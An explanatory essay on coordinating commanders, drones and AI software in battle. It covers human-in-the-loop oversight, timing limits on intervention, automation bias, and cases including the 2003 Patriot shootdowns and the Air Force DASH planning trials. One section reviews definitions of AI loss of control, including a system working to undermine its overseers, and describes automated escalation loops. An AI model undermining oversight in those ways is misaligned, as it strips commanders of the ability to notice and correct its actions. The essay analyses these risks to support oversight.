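# Coordinating commanders, drones and AI in battle, and the risk of losing control

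## How battles are commanded, and where drones and AI enter

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment that a commander uses to direct forces and learn what they are doing. For most of the twentieth century, commanders relied on radio, paper maps and large staffs. Armed forces are now adding drones, in numbers too large for each to have its own pilot, and AI software that merges sensor data, drafts plans, assigns tasks to drones and picks out possible targets. The United States pursues much of this under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors of all its armed services into one network. Armed forces want these systems mainly for their speed. The main danger is that the people responsible for a fast operation stop understanding it, or understand it too late to change anything.

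The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command, starts from the observation that no one person can know enough to make every important decision in combat, or keep up with the number of them. Commanders therefore delegate decisions to subordinates. The Army calls this mission command and traces it to the reforms Prussia made after Napoleon defeated its army. Under the manual's rule, which assumes that subordinates are people, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for the decisions their subordinates make with it.

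### An attack on a supply column

In an invented example, a brigade holds the west bank of a river. After dark, an enemy column of twelve supply trucks sets out for the east bank, and the brigade commander wants it stopped. The commander has a battery of howitzers and a drone unit with thirty small aircraft, some carrying cameras and others explosives. The order contains one short paragraph in the commander's own words: the enemy on the east bank must get no ammunition before dawn, the bridge must stay up because the brigade will cross it tomorrow, and nobody may fire into the village beside the road.

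That paragraph is the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and limits that lets subordinates act without further orders. Suppose the plan says to fire at 23:00, but at 22:55 the column halts in the village and the radio to headquarters fails. The plan doesn't cover this situation, but the leader of the drone unit knows what the attack is for and what the commander wants to protect, and so waits until the trucks are back on open road and calls for artillery at 23:20. Under the manual, subordinates who cannot reach their commander must depart from orders that no longer fit, so long as they stay within the intent.

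The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Here, a camera drone finds the column, a second one fixes its coordinates, and both follow it down the road. In the "target" step, a staff officer matches howitzers to the first and last trucks and explosive drones to those between, checks the distance to the village and gets the commander's approval. Then the battery and the drones attack, and a camera drone counts the burning trucks.

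*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the times for a real chain from sighting to strike. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber turned toward the place, and by 3 p.m. there was a crater. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the aircraft had its new target, and software can shorten that part most. But American troops captured Hussein alive eight months later, and a faster chain would not have corrected a wrong report.

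Armies had ways of saving time before they had AI. For targets that may vanish within minutes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, advises staffs to settle as much as possible in advance. It also notes that a commander on the scene who knows the higher commander's intent can cut the delay between detection and attack. Both methods save time because people understand more beforehand, whereas software can save time without adding to anyone's understanding.

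### Five places for software

AI can first enter when sensor data is combined. The brigade has drone video, radar returns and intercepted radio calls, and software can merge them into one map with twelve truck symbols on it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, describes a commercial product of this sort, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts, and answers questions typed in plain English. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that the US military's Maven Smart System takes less than a minute to process satellite imagery for strike recommendations, a job that once took twelve hours.

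Software can then propose courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out the force's mission, such as using artillery alone, or drones first and then artillery on anything that stops. Programs that rank these options date back to the 1970s, when they used hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data. With either kind, the commander chooses from a list, and an option missing from it, such as letting the column through and hitting the depot it leads to, may not occur to anyone.

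A person or software must also assign tasks to the drones. One person cannot steer thirty aircraft at once, but software called an orchestrator can turn one operator's order into tasks for many unmanned vehicles, deciding which drone watches and which attacks. Drones that coordinate with each other without anyone steering them individually are called a swarm.

Target nomination is a separate job from fusion, though on a screen it can look like part of the map. For example, fusion software may show twelve vehicles on a road, and nomination software then labels them military trucks and ranks the third, which is riding low on its axles, as the first to strike.

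The last place AI enters is the weapon itself. Software on a drone or missile can track the target for the final seconds of flight, which matters when jamming cuts the radio link. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. They point out that this many frames would last about nine and a quarter hours at cinema speed, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people in the vehicle it picks. The comparison is a bit unfair because developers choose training frames for variety, unlike the frames of a film, but the frame count alone doesn't establish that the missile is reliable.

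### Advice, action and the position of the human

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. In the brigade's attack, the software for fusion, courses of action and target nominations is normally decision support, while the seeker in the drone's nose may make the drone an autonomous weapon. Assignment can belong to either category, depending on whether it amounts to an order to fire. An orchestrator gives such an order when it sends explosive drones at targets it has nominated, but not when it sends camera drones to look at a road.

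Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of "AI" in general misses the difference between decision support and autonomous weapons. With decision support, they worry that people will leave serious judgements to the system and merely sign off on them. With autonomous weapons, they worry more about reliability. The law and the public debate have concentrated on autonomous weapons, as has the US military's Directive 3000.09, but decision support is just as deadly when everyone accepts its recommendations.

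Matei and Reed give an example, perhaps without meaning to. They favour AI in command, and argue that detailed data should flow up to headquarters while short, selected guidance flows down. In their opening vignette, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut gets a single alert about a suspected armoured column, with a suggestion that it may mark an artillery staging point. The captain requests a strike without looking at the full feeds, and the strike goes ahead. They present this as command without information overload, but the captain knew only what the software had passed on about the target, and could hardly have decided otherwise.

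Three phrases describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which "in" and "on" differ in kind, because the output cannot happen without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop can only correct an output that would happen anyway. If the operator falls asleep, howitzers that need a person's approval don't fire, but drones that a person only supervises keep attacking.

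*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), writing about civilian systems, notes that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when volume rises, and that people who monitor a system become less vigilant over time. It adds a position "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance but see harm to individuals late. A brigade commander who reads a drone unit's summary in the morning is in this position.

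*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) replaces the three positions with five grades. Assistive AI gathers data and recommends; advisory AI ranks options and begins to shape perception before anyone deliberates; supervisory autonomy carries out limited tasks while a human oversees; conditional autonomy selects and acts within an approved set of missions; and high autonomy leaves no human judgement at the moment of action. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, whatever the grade. That seems right, though they offer no measurements for it. Their standard of "meaningful human involvement" is also broad. It requires that people can understand, allow, challenge or override outputs at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". Under that wording, an engineer who set the parameters two years before a strike could count as the human involved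 in it.

### The timing condition

Oversight of a weapon in action has a minimum requirement that fits on one line:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the effect becomes irreversible

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) states that control of military robots is meaningful only if the operator has time to understand the incoming information and make a decision, and that commanders must weigh that time against the advantage of acting. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) puts the usual window for effective intervention in fast systems, such as autonomous vehicles and industrial robots, at a few seconds or even milliseconds.

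These made-up numbers illustrate the condition. An explosive drone circling over the road begins its dive at a truck twenty seconds before impact. It needs the last three seconds to pull out, so an abort order must arrive within seventeen. The operator takes four seconds to notice the alert, seven to see that the truck is an ambulance and three to decide, and the order takes one second to reach the drone. The order therefore arrives after fifteen seconds, two seconds before the deadline, and the ambulance survives.

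If jamming garbles the order so that it takes five seconds to get through, the total rises to nineteen seconds and the abort comes too late, even though the operator was no slower. An abort can also come too late on a clean link if two drones dive at once. The operator finishes with the first at second fourteen and needs another eleven seconds (seven, three and one) for the second, so that order arrives at second twenty-five, eight seconds late. If each drone alerted the operator and circled for fifteen more seconds before diving, the operator would have thirty-two seconds, enough for both, but trucks could escape or the enemy could shoot the drones down in that time. Adding a second operator would also solve the problem. Average times are misleading too, because someone who usually needs fifteen seconds will sometimes need twenty.

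The right-hand side of the inequality also needs care. A howitzer shell may fly for half a minute, but no one can call it back, so its effect becomes irreversible when the gun fires, not when the shell lands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that an AI agent that asks permission after committing to an irreversible action is giving people notification rather than control. For the same reason, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency kill switches and rollbacks will always help.

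### Losing control, by degrees

People use "loss of control" to mean very different things. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reviewed recent definitions and found that most concern losing control of the AI itself, either because human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose system or because the system works to undermine its overseers. Stix and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, say that no actionable definition exists and propose sorting cases by severity and persistence. Chin and colleagues object that hardly anyone defines control before describing its loss. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. This requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with whatever arises in the surroundings, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of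 the whole.

In battle, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption is enough. Control also exists at several levels. The brigade might lose one drone to a software fault and still stop the column, which is a small loss of control at a low level. Or every drone might obey perfectly and destroy all twelve trucks but also bring down the bridge, so the commander loses the larger goal.

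This definition is too broad for war. The enemy tries to stop a commander from reliably achieving goals, so an outgunned brigade that lost a battle would count as having "lost control" even if its officers could see everything and halt any weapon at will. A narrower definition fits better. Loss of control is the condition in which the responsible humans can no longer notice, understand or correct what an operation is doing in time to matter. It ranges from cases that barely count, such as a drone that ignores its operator for ten seconds over an empty field, to serious ones, such as thirty drones that attack everything on a road until their batteries run out. An unintended engagement, which is a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, is one sign of trouble, but a force can have one and recover control immediately.

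A brigade can arrive in this condition by four routes, and they call for different remedies.

The system may make a mistake. The fusion software may classify two buses in the column as trucks, or a seeker may lock on to a barn. Chin and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or predict her path. A person can keep such mistakes from causing harm if they can catch them in time.

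People can also trust the system too much and fail to object when it errs or merely guesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and it gets worse when the machine has a good record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points to wartime cases in which officers approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds without examining how it had classified anyone. Practice may not fix this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight needs, so people are least ready for the rare events where those skills matter most. Matei and Reed warn of the opposite problem, that a commander who can see every truck on a screen will be tempted to direct every drone and so lose the advantage of subordinates who think for themselves.

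When the drone unit's leader lost radio contact, he or she could still act on the commander's intent by asking what the commander would want. When a drone loses its link, its operator can no longer direct it, and it follows whatever rules its makers and operators loaded beforehand: return, land, circle, or carry on and attack. Wood and colleagues describe the attacking option as a fail-safe that lets a mission succeed despite jamming. That is fair if the target is a tank in an empty field and the operator chose it a moment earlier. But if the column has since stopped in the village, the order "do not fire into the village" protects people only if somebody turned it into coordinates. The order "keep the bridge, we need it tomorrow" likewise helps only if somebody foresaw that the attack might affect the bridge.

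The remaining route to losing control is that the enemy's actions and the system's reactions happen too fast for anyone to keep up. This can happen without a fault, a gullible officer or jamming. Say the enemy sends up interceptors against the drones, and the orchestrator diverts six drones to hit the launchers. Automated defences across the river treat this as a wider assault and open fire. The brigade's software then proposes those guns as new targets, though some are next to houses. Two minutes later the brigade is fighting a battle that nobody ordered, even though each step made sense. Chin and colleagues compare such loops to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies the last. Slower reactions, or a limit on how far the software may widen the fight, might help, but a better classifier would not help much.

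### Kinds of opacity

Opacity means that the people responsible cannot tell why a system produced an output. The term covers at least four different problems.

The model may be opaque. A network trained on images holds its knowledge in a vast number of learned values, and an officer can't tell from them why it labelled a bus a truck. The data can also be opaque, even if the model is simple. The map shows a definite symbol but not that it came from a single blurred frame and a radio call. The first part of Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which commanders judge a strike through the same data systems that recommended it, so the results are inferences and the error reinforces itself. In the example, software that mistook the buses for trucks would afterwards count two more trucks as destroyed.

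Group behaviour is opaque in a different way. Each drone may follow rules that fit on one page, while the pattern that thirty of them produce together surprises even an engineer who knows those rules. Wood and colleagues expect that the "reasoning" of swarms may be fully alien to humans, which would hamper oversight during an attack and complicate the review afterwards. Finally, speed makes even an understandable process hard to follow. A log could record every step of the two-minute battle across the river clearly enough for anyone to follow the next morning, but nobody would have time to read it at 23:22.

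A commander cannot see inside a battery officer's head either, but can question that officer, knows how officers train, and can hold this one to account. Much of that is missing with software. Still, the comparison shows that full understanding is too high a bar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people need not understand every internal computation if bounded permissions and independent authorisation keep the consequences within limits they can assess. An opaque drone that physically cannot leave a two-kilometre stretch of empty road is less worrying than a transparent one that can roam the whole province, provided the limit holds.

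### Five questions for any real system

A human's presence somewhere in the process is therefore little evidence of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that approval is only a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and some way to change the result. These four requirements, plus a record, give five questions to ask about any system, trial or incident.

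1. Who decides? The answer should name a person and a moment. If the only human choice was to switch the system on, that was the decision, however many people sat at screens afterwards.

2. What do they see? A truck symbol, a confidence score and the raw video support very different judgements. It also matters whether the person has any source that the software did not select.

3. How long do they have? This is the timing condition, and it needs figures for the busiest minute. A calm demonstration with one target says little about ten.

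4. How can they stop it? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates two things that are easy to confuse: whether the overseer is able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. A sergeant with an abort button and no permission to press it fails on one count, and a general in charge of a shell already in the air fails on the other.

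5. What record remains? Annett and Giordano ask for decision logs that an auditor can check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers need a record of actions and not just of predictions. For the column on the river road, a file showing that the software rated a vehicle "truck, 91 per cent" is of limited use. An investigator would want to know what the operator had on the screen, when the drone began its dive, and whether anyone tried to call it off.

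## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. The US Army has fielded it since 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American jet, and the jet's pilot fired on the radar. These incidents offer unusually good evidence on how people supervise an automated weapon, because official inquiries and an Army psychologist studied them for years afterwards.

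A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck where two soldiers sit at screens, and it reports to a battalion command centre. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes: semi-automatic, with a human in the loop, and automatic, with a human only on the loop. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war confident in it.

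In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the system misclassified it as a missile.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

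The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains why Patriot labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile. The system classified a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an identification signal. Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a jet coming down to land met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

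In identification friend or foe (IFF), a unit on the ground sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query, called Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

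The crew were also working without their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It suspected that poor communications had also kept the Mode 1 codes from reaching them.

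According to the British summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The British figure may be the time available, and Hawley's the time the crew took. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley blames both shootdowns on reliance on automatic mode, whereas the British summary describes the crew launching the missile themselves and does not name the mode.

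US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, doubted the official account. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he argued that the only anti-radiation missile in the region flew at more than 2,000 feet per second, while the Tornado was flying at roughly 800, and asked how software could confuse the two. He also inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off, which would leave no independent proof that the crew had queried the Tornado properly.

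### The F-16

On 24 March, an American missile of the kind Postol had in mind hit a Patriot battery. A Patriot radar had locked on to a US Air Force F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot had apparently mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

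It is much less clear what the battery was doing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew was sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire and had left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the system. However, Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the battery, recalled in The Register's article that everyone there mistook the American missile's explosion for a mortar attack, so the mortar story may be a result of the missile strike rather than an explanation for it. Neither account gives the symbol on the battery's screen or how many seconds anyone had to react.

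When a Patriot locked onto them, aircrews threw their aircraft into evasive turns and made frantic calls to radar planes to get the lock broken, according to the historian Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each target checked again before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

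Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of how one was shot down. Operators at one battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery reported that a missile was heading towards it. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch.

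According to unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the second battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the crew's position. One more tab would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

Hawley gives a different account of the launch, in which nobody decided to shoot. The launchers had been kept on standby as a precaution. The officer directing the battle at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were still in automatic mode, which meant that a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready. The first available launcher did so.

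Hawley also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference rather than a missile. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted spot and found White's jet there. According to Central Command's summary, however, the operators misidentified the jet itself. A better way to tell jets from missiles might have prevented the error Central Command described, but it would do little about a false track.

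About 100 miles to the south, the label for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown object to ballistic missile on a third battery's screen. Riggs's sources say that the battery's officers had orders to launch but held fire to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. Because they were further back, they had time to check the data, which the crew at the front did not.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer at the command centre for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. Investigators had little evidence because, by Riggs's account, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

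### How a small error rate produces many false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Patriot, Navy ships and radar planes did not share a single picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days and some 41,000 friendly flights.

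Those figures allow a simple calculation. Suppose the system always recognises a real missile, and let *p* be the chance that one friendly flight sets off a missile alarm. Then:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *p*)

The Board's summary gives no value for *p*, so the error rates here are assumptions.

| Chance of a false alarm per friendly flight | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
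|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system that makes one error per thousand flights will produce about four false alarms in every five. A crew who know only that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" will expect most alarms to be real.

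Each flight could also pass several batteries. The Board counted about 60 batteries and put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every battery had seen every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million sightings, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false alarms. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, many of which did not correspond to any aircraft. With only 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 4 per cent of missile symbols would have been correct.

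A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the row with 41 false alarms, adding an IFF check that fails to identify one friendly aircraft in twenty would leave about two false alarms and raise the share of alarms that are real from 18 to 81 per cent. Patriot gained less than this from IFF because its classification already took the missing reply into account, so the crew's IFF check on the Tornado added little independent evidence. The agreement between batteries over the F/A-18 was also weak evidence, because both ran the same kind of system and may have been picking up the same interference.

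The calculation doesn't show that crews should have held fire. It uses an average for the whole month, and an alarm was more likely to be real when intelligence pointed to an attack, as it did near Karbala. A missile that got through might also have carried a chemical warhead into a camp of several thousand soldiers. Given that risk, a crew with no time to learn more might reasonably fire on an 18 per cent chance, but the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did have time.

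### Crews trained to trust the system

Most of the failures that Hawley describes happened long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and the Army did not cover it in training. They assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether operators could. After 1991 the Army also cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

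Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Vigilance and skill both fade during such long monitoring. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for its "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

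Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the diagnosis. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view, and asked for more operator control and training on confusing, surprising situations.

Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, yet recommends better training so that they can do it. Both can be true, since training may reduce errors without making supervision dependable. But this means that "the operator can always intervene" is a weak safety argument even when the operator is good.

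### Why not simply put people back in charge?

Patriot did well against real ballistic missiles. The Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. An Iraqi missile could fly at up to three times the speed of sound, which left operators minutes or seconds to respond. Hawley, though critical, accepts that such an engagement is too complex and too quick for a person to control step by step. A mass attack would be harder to handle, and operators who trusted the system too little could then let missiles through.

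This is a good argument for automating the interception, but a weaker one for automating the decision that the object is a missile. If the system mislabels an aircraft as a missile, the aircraft falls under rules written for something much faster, and the crew hurry unnecessarily.

The opposite policy, adopted after the second shootdown, had its own risks. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Units now needed the Air Force's specific approval for any launch, which would often have come too late against a ballistic missile. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

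### What changed

The Army replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement when it is on, as Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). This restores the human in the loop without the trap that caught the officer at the command centre. The Army also revised the software, tried out a larger command post so that decisions would not be left to two people in a truck, and taught trainees to question the system's labels. On the British side, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

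These changes did not solve the problem. When the Army tested the new software in 2006, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, making errors that Hawley found similar to those of 2003. The Army bought more training equipment but did not adopt the new teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important. In 2017 Hawley still judged training too short. Crews still changed jobs before they became proficient, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

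### Later shootdowns

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier force. This time a person clearly decided to fire. Navy investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

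Automation still played a part, because it supplied the captain's information about the situation. The ship's IFF kept failing, and sailors on watch did not know it was out. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown". The Navy later discovered that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the automated combat system on these ships.

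Gettysburg was isolated too, though less completely than the battery in Kuwait. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it directed. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer running the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have stopped the second.

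The United States has lost four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). Three were F-15s lost in the early weeks, in what CBS News calls a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident (*Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, 2026). The fourth was an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command has preliminarily attributed that loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after a series of Iranian drone and missile launches (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). It is still investigating, and it is too early to blame automation, because that description fits a pilot who misread an accurate display as well as one who trusted a wrong label.

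## AI-written battle plans in the US Air Force's DASH experiments

Staff who use AI to plan an attack have to judge a whole plan, which may depend on hundreds of facts about aircraft, fuel, weapons and weather, whereas a Patriot crew had to judge one label on a screen. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested planning software in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies build tools in a week or two, and military crews use them in simulated battles. In the most striking result, 97 per cent of one tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made, and the software took less than a minute, compared with 19 minutes for people.

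### How a staff builds a plan

Army staffs turn orders from a higher headquarters into their own orders through seven steps called the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way to apply critical and creative thinking. The staff studies the mission and the enemy, works out several courses of action, plays each one through against an imagined opponent and compares the results. The commander chooses one course of action, or combines parts of several, and the staff writes the orders.

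For each option, officers compare the strength of the two sides, place units on a map and give them tasks. The process is less orderly in practice. In *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), a former coach of Army units describes staff sections that hastily read their own part of the order while the operations officer skips ahead to the options without considering what the enemy might do.

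The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests for a course of action: the force can carry it out with the available time and resources, its benefits justify its drawbacks, it achieves the purpose, it differs from the other options, and it covers every task. The commander then sets the criteria for choosing among the options that pass. Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria* gives risk, supply, politics and likely casualties as examples.

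Most brigade staffs need more than a day to produce a full order. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, plan on a much smaller scale. In DASH, crews working without software took 16 to 19 minutes to come up with options.

### How software builds one

The Air Force has mapped more than 50 decision points in battle management, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, and DASH has concentrated on three. First, software works out the possible actions for a target or other object. It then ranks the weapons or other means of carrying out each action. Last, it adds any support the best match needs, such as refuelling or jamming, and does the same for the next match on the list. Companies could choose their own methods, so the tools work differently.

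Suppose a battle manager wants to silence an enemy radar. The software needs a list of aircraft with their positions, fuel and weapons, a description of the radar, and the rules a plan must not break, such as a deadline or a hospital that nobody may bomb near. It then generates combinations and throws out those that break a rule. Ten aircraft, four weapons and 25 routes already give 1,000 combinations for one target. The software scores what is left, perhaps with a formula like this:

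score = 100 × chance of success − minutes until it takes effect − 200 × chance of losing an aircraft

The battle manager sees the highest scores as a ranked list. With made-up numbers, it might look like this:

| Plan | Chance of success | Minutes | Chance of losing an aircraft | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infrared-guided missile from nearby jets | 90% | 12 | 5% | 68 |
| Satellite-guided bomb from a distant bomber | 85% | 25 | 2% | 56 |
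| Jamming aircraft | 60% | 8 | 1% | 50 |

If thick cloud covers the radar, the infrared missile can't detect it. The missile's chance of success might drop to 20 per cent and its score to −2, but software without weather data will still rank it first. The formula also treats a 1 per cent risk of losing an aircraft as equal to a two-minute delay. A commander might strongly disagree with that trade-off but wouldn't see it in a ranked list.

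A language model can instead read the orders as ordinary text and write a plan directly, or it can translate the orders into numbers that a conventional program uses to search for a plan.

### The three rounds of 2025

The first DASH experiment took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools to work out which actions, including attack, rescue and resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers fought one simulated battle unaided and then a similar one with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the same error rate, the tools also produced about three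 times as many wrong answers. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the crews used the tools in their second battle.

In the second round, that summer, the task was to choose a weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 100 a minute, which is too many for anyone to read. For one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, 600 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, compared with 1,800 at 70 per cent.

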